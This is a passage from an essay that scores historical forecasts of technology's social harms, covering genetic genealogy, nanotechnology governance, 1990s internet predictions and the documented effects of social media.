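In April 2018, police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo for murders committed in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to family-tree websites, where people compare their DNA to find relatives, and found distant cousins of the killer. Genealogists traced the cousins back to shared ancestors, then searched the ancestors' descendants for men of the right age who had lived in the right places.

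DeAngelo did not need to have taken a test himself. A team led by the geneticist Yaniv Erlich estimated in 2018 that about 60% of Americans of European descent had a third cousin or closer relative in a database of 1.28 million people. American police have since used the method in hundreds of cases, solving murders and identifying bodies. But one person's DNA test can also expose relatives who never consented.

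The testing company 23andMe had a similar weakness. In 2023, hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 customer accounts. Because the company let customers see information about their genetic relatives, the hackers could copy data on 6.9 million people. In March 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy, with the data of about 15 million customers among its main assets. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policy, but a different buyer might have won.

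Wexler's group had put the criminal justice system and the "ownership and control of genetic information" on its list, but it did not describe either mechanism. The group was thinking of institutions that would demand genetic information from reluctant people, but millions of customers paid to hand it over. This was hard to imagine in 1990, when the government expected to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years to sequence one genome. By 2019 a genome cost about $1,000, and the simpler tests that most hobbyists buy cost much less.

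### Did the programme change decisions?

ELSI research reached lawmakers. Dolan and colleagues trace one route from a working-group task force on insurance, through President Clinton's failed health care bill, to a 1996 law that stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing illness. They also credit ELSI research with contributing to GINA and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling against patents on natural genes, and with improving consent forms for genetic studies. They work in the field themselves, and one of their institutions receives money from the programme. GINA had other supporters, including testing companies that wanted customers. Even so, the evidence of influence on law is stronger for the programme than for most of the forecasters in earlier sections.

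The working group's independence did not last. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for a book on behavioural genetics, and Andrews resigned, accusing his institute of interfering. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced her for a time, suggested splitting the genome budget equally between science and the study of its social consequences. Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy ordered an evaluation. The *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recommended moving policy work to a separate committee under the health secretary, and the remaining members of the working group resigned.

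Later advisory groups mainly reviewed grants and suggested research priorities. In 2005 one of them concluded that a research programme inside the government could not effectively present policy recommendations to Congress. The health department created advisory committees on genetics, but the last one closed in 2011, several years before police began searching family-tree sites.

### Grey goo and small particles

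The ELSI programme became a model for nanotechnology. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, required the government to study social and ethical concerns alongside the science and to seek the public's views, for example through citizens' panels. Congress named some remote possibilities in the act, including artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity, and asked for a study of self-replicating machines.

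The self-replicating machines came from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer Eric Drexler. He imagined a microscopic device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion devices. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw material first. People called the result "grey goo". Drexler wrote in 2004 that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that could replicate in the wild. Nobody has built such a machine. Grey goo is a false alarm so far, since no ban or safeguard explains its absence.

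In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report in July 2004 that gave grey goo little weight and concentrated on loose nanoparticles. A substance that is safe in lumps may be harmful as a fine powder, because small particles can enter cells and have more surface for their volume, where chemical reactions take place. Cutting a one-millimetre cube into cubes 100 nanometres wide, for example, multiplies its surface area by 10,000. The academies recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, that factories handle them as hazardous, and that labels on consumer products mention them.

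Some later evidence supported the academies. In 2008, researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation like that caused by asbestos. In 2014, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Nobody has found widespread disease among people who work with nanoparticles, although any cancers could take decades to appear, as those from asbestos do. Particle toxicity counts as partly foreseen because the academies had the mechanism right, but the known harm to people is small.

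Governments acted on some of this advice. Since 2013, European law has required cosmetics makers to mark nanomaterials in ingredient lists. Safety research went less well. A British government advisory council found in 2007 that the country had spent only about £3 million in five years on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. In 2008, American auditors found that 22 of the 119 projects that agencies had counted as nanotechnology safety research in 2006 were mainly about something else.

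### Anticipatory governance

The largest American centre for the social study of nanotechnology opened at Arizona State University in 2005, with $6.2 million from the National Science Foundation for its first five years. Its director, the political scientist David Guston, called its approach anticipatory governance, which *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013) defines as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He did not want the centre to produce another list of predictions.

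The centre tried to build this capacity in three ways. For foresight, its staff wrote short descriptions of several plausible future products and asked people to discuss them, without saying which was most likely. For engagement, it involved the public. In 2008, 74 people at six sites across the country studied the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities and wrote recommendations. For integration, it worked with laboratories so that scientists would consider the social side of their research while they could still change it. Guston (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance*, described this last aim as making research and development more "reflexive".

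### Nordmann's objection and Guston's reply

Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science, thought that much of the work on the ethics of nanotechnology was wasted effort. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a trick in arguments about the future. A writer begins with "if" and a remote possibility, such as a machine that can read minds, and follows it with "then" and a problem that seems to need attention now, such as protecting the privacy of thoughts. By the end, the reader has forgotten that the machine may never exist.

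Nordmann's practical complaint was that "ethical concern is a scarce resource". A philosopher who spends a year on immortality has a year less for nanoparticle toxicity, which he considered the first real problem that nanotechnology had raised. He also thought that speculation could be used to demand support for research. One advocate of life extension had compared defeating ageing to saving lives with medicine, a comparison that could easily lead to accusing sceptics of letting people die.

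Grey goo fits Nordmann's argument very well, but some of his other examples have since become real concerns. He mocked the idea that brain interfaces would threaten mental privacy, yet in 2024 Colorado and California passed laws to protect data from people's nervous systems. His examples also included the claim that lawmakers would have to adapt criminal law to autonomous machines, which is now an ordinary subject for lawyers. A government that followed his advice in 2007 would not have worried about molecular factories and immortality, which still do not exist, but it would also have put off dealing with two problems that arose within twenty years.

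The philosopher Rebecca Roache objected in 2008 that unlikely events can still deserve attention if the stakes are high enough. The same argument supported the pause before Asilomar. It is sound in principle, but it gives little help in choosing between the many unlikely disasters a writer can invent.

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann later described Guston's method, anticipatory governance, as preparedness based on knowledge of what may come, and argued instead for institutions that adapt and learn quickly. Guston answers that by anticipation he means practising a response, which does not depend on knowing the future. People who lift weights become stronger without knowing what they will have to carry. A laboratory that has practised discussing an imaginary product may notice trouble with a real one sooner.

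On this reading the two men mostly agree, since both want institutions that can respond to surprises. They disagree about whether imagining futures helps to build them. Guston concedes in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* that these methods may not be complete solutions, but says they can help to steer technology "toward humane ends".

The most direct evidence comes from a project that Erik Fisher led at the Arizona centre. It placed social scientists and humanities scholars in about twenty laboratories, usually for 12 weeks, to ask researchers why they were making each decision and what else they could do. Fisher and his colleagues reported that some laboratories changed their safety practices, their waste disposal or the design of an experiment. These changes were small, and Fisher's team was judging its own project. Nobody has shown that the centre altered a major decision by a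 company or a regulator.

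## The internet in the 1990s

The internet had no counterpart to the genome project's ethics programme. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the same year the government stopped running the internet's main American network, so most forecasts came from journalists, engineers and entrepreneurs. But researchers working for the government had studied a very similar technology in 1982.

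### The wrong device

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, published *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, a study for the National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages of text one way to a television. Videotex was two-way, over a telephone line or cable, so people could also shop, bank and send messages. The researchers expected 40% of American households to have two-way service by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story shared by HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early online mailing list.

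Videotex failed in the United States, where the newspaper company Knight-Ridder closed its service in 1986 after losing about $50 million. But in August 2000 about 41% of American households had internet access, which they used for much the same purposes as videotex. The table scores the study's main social predictions, as reported by HUMAN-NETS Digest, the Pew Research Center and *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982).

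| Prediction | What came | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Data about people's preferences and behaviour flow out of the home | Websites and devices collected it on a vast scale | Foreseen |
| Some people lack access | Poor and rural households lagged for decades | Foreseen |
| Custom news no longer has to be varied or objective | Partisan sites and personalised news spread | Foreseen |
| People form groups by interest, and older ties weaken | Such groups spread, but mostly alongside older ties | Partly foreseen |
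| Politicians or sellers manipulate users | They tried, with disputed success | Partly foreseen |
| Much more work moves into the home by 1998 | Working from home stayed uncommon until 2020 | Partly foreseen |
| Home banking makes branches less important and creates national "super banks" | Both happened, but the banks grew mainly through mergers | Partly foreseen |
| Families take over much of their children's schooling | Most children still go to school | False alarm |
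| The two-party system ends | It did not | False alarm |
| Voters regularly settle routine questions electronically | They do not | False alarm |

In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly asks whether "videotex" counts as a correct forecast. It was a disaster for a company making the terminals, but a legislator who had prepared for its effects on privacy would have been ready for the web. The researchers had identified what people could do with a two-way information service at home, and most of those uses did not depend on the equipment. They did worse on schools and elections, where laws and habits kept the old arrangements in place. Their record may look better than it was, because Pew selected many of these passages when the web was already familiar.

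The researchers also thought that adoption would depend mainly on advertisers, who could cover part of the cost. Lauren Weinstein, a computer specialist, replied on the mailing list that advertisers wanted more than a screen of 40 by 24 characters could show. Weinstein was right about videotex, but the web could show pictures, and there the researchers' prediction proved correct.

### Four thousand predictions

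Elon University has the largest collection of early forecasts about the internet. In 2003 Janna Anderson, a professor there, and 65 undergraduates gathered more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. They first listed 200 well-known internet figures, then searched for those names in books, newspapers and magazines, and also recorded any predictions by other people that they came across. Elon University acknowledges that Bill Gates of Microsoft and Nicholas Negroponte, who founded MIT's Media Lab, are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The list of 200 names may also favour people who were still famous in 2003. Anderson's team did not grade the predictions.

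Elon does not give a count for each topic, but nearly 200 statements are about education. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), an earlier study of 244 predictions in the press, gives a better idea of the balance between topics. It found that the largest group was general claims that the internet would change society. It also found slightly more interest in how people would use the internet than in how society would change.

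Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists the database's eight topics and 62 named subtopics. One topic, "Controversial Issues", covers most of the decade's worries, including pornography, unequal access, copyright, crime and privacy. None of the named subtopics is about monopoly or false information.

### Pornography, access and copying

In July 1995 *Time* put "cyberporn" on its cover. The story relied on an undergraduate's study, which reported that 83.5% of the pictures in certain discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon pointed out that such pictures were a small part of the internet. They made up about 3% of messages on Usenet, the system of discussion groups, and Usenet carried about 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.3% of internet traffic.

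In February 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to show "indecent" material online to anyone under 18. The Supreme Court struck down the main provisions in 1997, largely because websites had no practical way to check ages and the law would have restricted what adults could say to one another. In 2025 the Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites. Although *Time* exaggerated the problem in 1995, children's exposure to online pornography counts as foreseen, since most American teenagers now see it.

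Unequal access also counts as foreseen, because the Commerce Department documented it in 1995, when few Americans were online. About 2.2 billion people worldwide still had no internet access in 2025.

Many forecasters expected the internet to destroy copyright. In 1994 Kevin Kelly, then an editor of *Wired* magazine, called the internet "a gigantic copy machine" and predicted that copyright law "as we know it" would be gone in 50 years. He thought the law should be based on how people used a work, not how many copies they made. The lawyer Mike Godwin had objected that use would be very hard to track on such a decentralised network.

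Napster, a service for sharing music files, appeared in 1999, and American recorded-music revenue roughly halved over the next fifteen years. Revenue recovered through streaming, which pays for each play, much as Kelly had suggested. Godwin's objection held for a decade, until most listeners moved to a few central services that could count every play. Mass copying therefore counts as foreseen, but copyright law is still firmly in force with 18 of Kelly's 50 years left.

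### Privacy and crime

By the mid-1990s, people had feared computer records for thirty years, but forecasters could now describe how the data would be created. Elon University quotes the MIT professor William Mitchell, who wrote that life online leaves trails "as inevitably as soft ground retains footprints". He asked who could combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Roy Want, a scientist at Xerox, helped invent a badge that sent an infrared signal every 15 seconds to let ceiling detectors locate the wearer. He expected people to carry such devices everywhere. Mobile phones later made this normal, so the loss of privacy counts as foreseen.

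Eric Schmidt, who later ran Google, warned about online crime in 1995. He said a criminal with a computer network could attack a million people, compared with perhaps one for a criminal with a gun. Five years later, a virus called ILOVEYOU infected millions of computers within days. In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI.

Attacks on infrastructure were partly foreseen. Security experts feared that terrorists would shut down telephones or air traffic control. The best-known attacks have come from governments and have been less destructive than those the experts feared. In December 2015, for example, hackers widely linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours.

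### The lonely internet user

In 1995, Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began a study in Pittsburgh of whether the internet isolates people. They gave each family a computer, a telephone line and free internet access, and recorded how long each person spent online. Participants answered questions about their mood and social lives at the start and again after one or two years.

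The results of HomeNet, a study of 169 people from 73 households, came out in 1998 and got wide press coverage. People who used the internet more talked less with their families and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. Each extra hour online per week was associated with a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66, and a 1% rise on a depression scale. But the study had no comparison group of families without the internet, and many participants were teenagers, whose social circles often change when they leave school.

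The fear that the internet would isolate people proved wrong for most users in the 1990s. Kraut's team reversed its conclusion in 2002, after following up 208 of the original participants and finding that most of the harm had disappeared. The team also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Those who used the internet more generally had better social lives and well-being, though outgoing people benefited and shy people tended to do worse. The results may have changed because more of people's friends and relatives were online by then.

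### Groups that hear only themselves

In 1995, Kraut told a Pittsburgh newspaper that the internet made it "more efficient to be parochial", but also brought people into contact with interests they would never have encountered locally. He could not tell which effect would be stronger.

In 1996, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT built a mathematical model of whether the internet would lead communities to mix or separate. They assumed that people have particular interests and time for only a limited number of contacts. For example, a beekeeper with time for ten regular contacts, in a village with two other beekeepers, must ordinarily choose at least eight people with other interests. Online, the beekeeper can replace those eight with other beekeepers, while someone who likes variety can replace ten similar neighbours with ten very different strangers. They concluded that as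 distance matters less, people's preferences increasingly determine whether communities mix or separate, so the model could not predict which would happen without evidence of those preferences.

Negroponte was enthusiastic about filtering. In *Being Digital* (1995) he described a personal electronic newspaper, the "Daily Me", which Quartz counts as a correct forecast of today's personalised feeds. The law professor Cass Sunstein thought filtering was dangerous. In *Republic.com* (2001) he argued that citizens need to come across subjects and opinions they did not choose, and that like-minded people who talk mainly to one another tend to become more extreme.

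The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this fear with American browsing records from 2009. The news sites visited by the average conservative had an audience that was 60.6% conservative, compared with 53.1% for the average liberal, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 10.4 points for national newspapers and about 30 for the friends people trusted. Most people visited a few large sites with mixed audiences. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Levi Boxell later found that political polarisation had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as older people.

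These results do not settle whether echo chambers exist on social media. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) finds that the answer depends on how researchers define and measure them, and warns that studies that find none may be harder to publish. Sunstein was partly right about the web before social media. Americans did become more polarised, but ordinary readers filtered their news much less than he expected.

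The fear was more accurate for extremists. Carlton Fitzpatrick, who trained federal police, warned in 1995 that distance no longer separated people "bound by hate and racism" and that computer networks would contribute to hate crimes. In 2019 a man who had spent years on far-right websites killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand.

### Barlow's declaration

On February 8, 1996, the day President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act, John Perry Barlow published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" from Davos, Switzerland. Barlow, a lyricist for the rock band the Grateful Dead and co-founder of a group that defended civil liberties online, told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." *This internet, on the ground* (2021) treats the declaration as the height of the decade's technological utopianism. Clinton came to hold a milder version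 of the same belief. In 2000 he wished China "good luck" with its attempts to control the internet.

Governments were able to control the internet more than Barlow expected. He had reasons for his confidence, since data could take many routes, users could hide their names, and a website could move to a friendlier country. But the cables enter a country at a limited number of points, and internet companies have staff and bank accounts that a government can reach. China filters traffic at its borders, holds Chinese companies responsible for what their users post, and blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009. Democracies have also applied their laws online. In 2000, a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users out of auctions of Nazi memorabilia.

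Barlow was right that skilled users could get around censorship, and some Chinese users still do. But censorship can work without stopping everyone, because most people will not take the trouble to evade it. Barlow's declaration did not foresee this, and many experts were still too optimistic fifteen years later. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reports that 51% of the experts consulted in 2011 expected technology firms to protect users from government interference by 2020.

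### A few large companies

George Gilder, a technology writer, predicted in 1994 that networks of equal computers would replace broadcasting and that there would be "no center at all". Many business forecasters expected buyers and sellers to deal directly. *Internet and Enterprise Strategy Revisited* (2026), which compares the expectations of 1996 with the outcome, finds that new middlemen replaced the old ones and that fewer firms now control visibility, payment and distribution.

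The same openness that excited Gilder helped these companies grow. On the internet, people anywhere can use the best search engine or the largest marketplace. Sellers go where the buyers are, which attracts more buyers. Economists had described this effect in the 1980s, and in 1998 the American government sued Microsoft partly because it feared that the company would use its dominance of personal computers to control web browsing. Officials therefore understood how one company could dominate, but they were watching Microsoft rather than Google, which was founded that year. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

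Google makes most of its money from advertising, which many forecasters also underrated. They wrote a lot about electronic cash and very small payments for articles, which hardly caught on. But Justin Hall, one of the first people to keep an online diary, wrote in 1995 that advertisers "will know us, and they will manipulate us". In a 1998 paper, Google's founders expected search engines that depended on advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

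The astronomer Clifford Stoll described the web's unreliable information more clearly than any other forecaster. He complained in 1995 that anyone could post anything, and that extreme messages often polarised online debates. But he also thought that online shopping would fail and that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He identified real faults in the web but wrongly expected them to keep people away.

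### The experts of 2004

In late 2004 Pew and Elon asked 1,286 people, about half of whom had been online before 1993, to judge 14 forecasts for 2014. The percentages in the table come from *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005).

| Forecast for 2014 | Agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack hits the network or the power grid | 66% | None did |
| Connected devices bring more surveillance and arrests | 59% | Police came to rely on phone data |
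| Most students spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | Few did |
| Work and leisure blur, changing family life | 56% | They did blur, mostly because of smartphones |
| 90% of Americans have fast internet at home | 52% | About 70% of adults did |
| Free, anonymous copying remains easy | 50% | It did |
| Extremist groups grow online | 48% | Islamic State recruited widely online |
| Larger social networks increase trust | 39% | Networks grew, but trust did not |
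| Most people filter out opposing views, making consensus very difficult | 32% | Polarisation grew, but few people filtered so heavily |
| More than half of votes are cast online | 32% | Almost none were |

The share of respondents who agreed with a forecast was a poor guide to whether it would come true. At least half accepted each of the first six forecasts, but three of those were wrong, including the most popular one. Respondents were rightly sceptical about online voting. Many complained that the questions combined several claims. For example, someone could expect social networks to grow but doubt that they would increase trust. The sample was also not random. POTs and PANs' *Predictions Ten Years Later*, a blog post by a telecommunications consultancy, likewise concluded that many of the experts had been wrong.

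Ten years later, experts were still predicting a catastrophic attack. Elon University's *Elon & Pew Research look at the chances of major cyber attacks* describes a 2014 survey that asked 1,642 people whether a cyberattack would cause widespread harm to a country's security by 2025. The question also specified tens of billions of dollars in damage, according to Next TV's *Pew*, and only 39% expected no such attack. No known attack met that description. The most expensive, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost about $10 billion.

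Some respondents' comments in the 2004 survey were more perceptive than its questions. One media analyst expected profits to go to new "digital media titans", and another respondent thought ownership by large corporations was a bigger concern than partisan news. But none of the survey's 14 forecasts was about the power of large internet companies. In the survey, "social networks" meant the people someone knows. Facebook had opened to Harvard students seven months before the survey. According to *It was twenty years ago today* (2011), few people in the mid-1990s foresaw how widely such sites would spread.

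## Social media before and after 2010

Facebook had 100 million users in August 2008 and a billion by October 2012. Until about 2010, people who worried about social media mostly worried about what users might do to one another. Later they worried more about the governments that used the sites and the companies that ran them.

The table scores the main fears about social media before 2010. The first two come from the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008). The third comes from *The Future of Reputation* (2007) by the law professor Daniel Solove, and the fourth from a 2007 essay on teenagers and MySpace by the researcher danah boyd.

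| Fear | What came | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adult strangers use the sites to prey on children | Meetings with strangers stayed rare, but criminals later blackmailed teenagers on a large scale | Partly foreseen |
| Young people bully and harass one another | Almost half of American teenagers report some form of it | Foreseen |
| One mistake follows a person for life | People lost jobs and friends over single posts | Foreseen |
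| Posts reach people they were not meant for | Employers, police and parents read them | Foreseen |

### The predator panic

In 2007, 53% of American adults agreed that online predators threatened the children in their homes. The popular television programme "To Catch a Predator" filmed men who arrived to meet someone they thought was a teenager. State attorneys general wanted social networks to verify users' ages, and in January 2008 they and MySpace agreed to set up the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, which Harvard's Berkman Center directed. Its members included MySpace, Facebook and Google, so companies that would have had to pay for age checks helped to evaluate the checks.

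Schrock and boyd (2008), in *Online Threats to Youth*, reviewed the research for the Task Force and called the alarm a "moral panic". Campaigners often quoted surveys in which one in five or one in seven young internet users had received an unwanted sexual solicitation in the past year. In the later survey, from 2005, the figure was 13%. The young people thought that 43% of the solicitors were under 18, 30% were 18 to 25, and 9% were older, with the rest of unknown age. Multiplying 13% by 9% suggests that roughly 1% of young users had been solicited by someone they took to be over 25. Four of the 1,500 respondents reported sexual contact with an adult they had met online. All four were 17 and in relationships with people in their early twenties.

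The Task Force concluded that bullying, mostly by other young people, was the most frequent threat. It also dismissed the prospects for age verification, the Associated Press reported in *Internet Fears Seen as Overblown* (2009). Henry McMaster, South Carolina's attorney general, called the findings "as disturbing as they are wrong", according to ARN, a technology trade publication. Connecticut's Richard Blumenthal complained that the research was outdated (Scientific American's *Social networking pedophilia*).

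Blumenthal had a point, since much of the research on police cases was older than the social networks, but newer data supported the Task Force. *Trends in Unwanted Online Experiences and Sexting* (Mitchell, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that most solicitations in 2010 took place on social networks, yet the share of young people who received one had fallen from 19% in 2000 to 9% in 2010. The share who were harassed had risen from 6% to 11%.

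The danger later grew in a different form, financial sextortion, in which a criminal with a fake account persuades a teenager, usually a boy, to send a nude picture and then demands money to keep it private. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the American tip line, received more than 50,000 reports of this in 2025, up from about 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC (2026)). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, at least three dozen American boys have killed themselves after becoming victims.

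Reports of online enticement, the tip line's broader category, grew from 6,334 in 2006 to 1.4 million in 2025, but the totals are not comparable because a 2024 law made companies report such cases. Just over 800 of the 2025 reports mentioned an offender travelling to meet a child.

The attorneys general therefore partly foresaw the problem. Strangers do use social networks to exploit minors, but mostly from a distance and often for money. The Task Force read the evidence of 2008 correctly, but low numbers that year could not show how criminals would use the same sites once most teenagers had cameras and could message strangers privately.

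### Lost reputations and unseen audiences

Solove's main example was a young woman in South Korea who refused to clean up after her dog on a train in 2005. Another passenger posted her picture, and within days strangers had identified her and were harassing her. Solove expected gossip, which had once stayed in a village and faded, to become permanent, searchable and worldwide. In 2013 Justine Sacco, an American publicist with about 170 Twitter followers, posted a joke about AIDS before an 11-hour flight. By the time she landed, it was among the most discussed subjects on Twitter, and her employer soon fired her.

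boyd explained why people exposed themselves. Online posts last, anyone can copy or search for them, and the writer cannot see who is reading. A teenager who writes for ten friends may also be writing for a future employer. In a 2018 survey by the recruitment company CareerBuilder, 70% of American employers said they checked candidates' social media.

Both authors were thinking mainly of human readers, though Solove had written about commercial databases in an earlier book. The best-known breach of privacy on Facebook came through software. Around 2014, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and Facebook's rules let its developer collect data about their friends as well. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people this way. There is little evidence that its targeted advertisements changed many votes.

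Penalties against Facebook were still growing in 2026. In September, a New Mexico jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had misled users 43.9 million times about their data, misinformation and hate speech. At up to $5,000 each time, the penalty came to $219 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta is confident it will win on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

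### Likes, ranked feeds and phones

Social media changed soon after people wrote these lists. In 2008 a teenager typically opened MySpace on a home computer and visited friends' pages one by one. Facebook had shown friends' updates on a single page since 2006. It added the "like" button in February 2009, and Twitter added a button for sharing other people's posts that November.

Likes gave users a public score to compare, and the company could use them to see how people reacted to every post. Software could then predict which posts each user would react to and put those first. Engineers tested small changes on thousands of users and kept the ones that made people stay longer. With smartphones, people no longer had to be at a desk to use social media. The share of American teenagers with a smartphone rose from 23% in 2011 to about 73% by 2015.

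Schrock and boyd acknowledged in 2008 that researchers had not yet considered mobile phones in depth. The like button did not exist yet, so they could not have studied it. More generally, an inventory of a social network's effects can go out of date before anyone acts on it, because the network can change for all its users within weeks, while a car or a reactor takes years to redesign.

### Morozov and the Arab uprisings

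In *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011, the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the belief, common after the 2009 protests in Iran, that the internet naturally helps people against dictators. He argued that governments could use it for propaganda, censorship and surveillance. Police could use an activist's list of online friends to identify others in the movement. Iranian authorities had already posted photographs of protesters and asked the public to name them.

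Tunisia's president fled in January 2011, and Egypt's resigned in February after protests that activists had promoted on Facebook. Wael Ghonim, who ran the best-known Egyptian page, said that giving people the internet was enough to liberate a society. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson later surveyed about 1,050 people who had joined the Cairo protests. About 28% had first heard of the protests on Facebook, compared with 48% face to face.

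Egypt's army took power in 2013, and the new government blocked hundreds of websites and jailed people for what they posted. Ghonim said publicly that he had been wrong. Authoritarian use of social media counts as foreseen, although Morozov paid less attention to how much social media could help a protest in its first weeks.

He also described bloggers who worked for the Kremlin inside Russia, but he did not expect the same methods to be used in an American election. Before the 2016 vote, employees of a company in St Petersburg posed as Americans online. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen their posts. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched a survey of American voters to their Twitter feeds and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or voting. Their study covered only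 Twitter and could not rule out a small effect in a close election. Nobody can say with confidence whether the interference changed the result.

### Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar were online before 2014, when mobile data suddenly became cheap. Millions of those who then came online used the internet almost only through Facebook. Soldiers ran pages that looked like fan sites for celebrities and used them to spread false stories about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

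United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hatred in Myanmar and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough. In early 2015, only two of its content reviewers could read Burmese.

The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades, so it is impossible to say how many people would have survived without Facebook, but the incitement is well documented. The problem was partly foreseen. Morozov had warned about the general danger of state propaganda and said that the internet could help nationalists and extremists. However, none of the works discussed here described a foreign company becoming a country's main source of news while employing almost nobody who could read its language.

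### Filter bubbles

Eli Pariser, an American political organiser, published *The Filter Bubble* in May 2011. Cass Sunstein had feared that people would choose a narrow "Daily Me" for themselves, but Pariser thought software would choose it for them without their noticing. Pariser, a liberal, liked reading conservative friends' posts, but he clicked on them less often than on liberal friends' posts, and Facebook gradually stopped showing them.

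He was right that ranked, personalised feeds would become normal, but it is much harder to establish whether they divide societies. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users, 61% of whom were willing to leave the site for four weeks for less than $102. They randomly assigned these users either to be paid to leave for the four weeks before the midterm elections or to carry on as usual. In 2020 outside academics worked with Meta on experiments with tens of thousands of users. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed the order or content of feeds, while Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter.

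| Experiment | Length | Political effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | An index of polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations; people also knew less news |
| Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts on Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | No detectable change in polarisation; people knew less news |
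| A third fewer posts from like-minded sources, 2020 | 3 months | No detectable change on eight measures of attitudes |
| Fewer or more hostile political posts on X, 2024 | 10 days | Feelings about the other party moved by about 2 points out of 100 |

Nyhan's team also found that the typical user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources and about 15% from opposing ones, so the bubble was real but incomplete. Showing Facebook users the newest posts first gave them more content from moderate friends and mixed sources, which supports Pariser, but also more from untrustworthy sources.

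The 2020 results are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they look. Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison probably contained less misinformation than usual. The experiments also changed only some individuals' feeds. If ranking makes politicians and newspaper coverage angrier, those people would still have been exposed to both.

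Some evidence of this wider effect comes from thousands of internal Meta documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021. Facebook had begun in 2018 to favour posts that provoked comments and reshares. Its researchers recorded one Polish party's estimate that it had responded by increasing the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. This is only one party's estimate, but no experiment on individual users could have detected such a change. Pariser foresaw personalised feeds, but it is too early to judge his claim that they would damage democracy.

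### The dispute over teenage mental health

In the main American government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 29% in 2021. Among boys it rose from about 4% to about 12%. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media were the main cause, because they cut into sleep and time with friends and led girls to compare themselves with edited pictures. He also argued that teenagers who quit social media by themselves lose touch with friends, so each one stays even if all would be better off leaving.

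Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has studied adolescents for twenty years, replied in *Nature* that the science did not support Haidt's claim. Two trends that rise together may have separate causes. Studies of large groups mostly find small or mixed associations, and some suggest that unhappy teenagers turn to social media rather than that social media makes them unhappy. Haidt answers that averages over all screen use and both sexes hide a stronger association among girls who use social media heavily.

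Experiments and natural experiments show that social media does some harm. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the population past about two people in every hundred.

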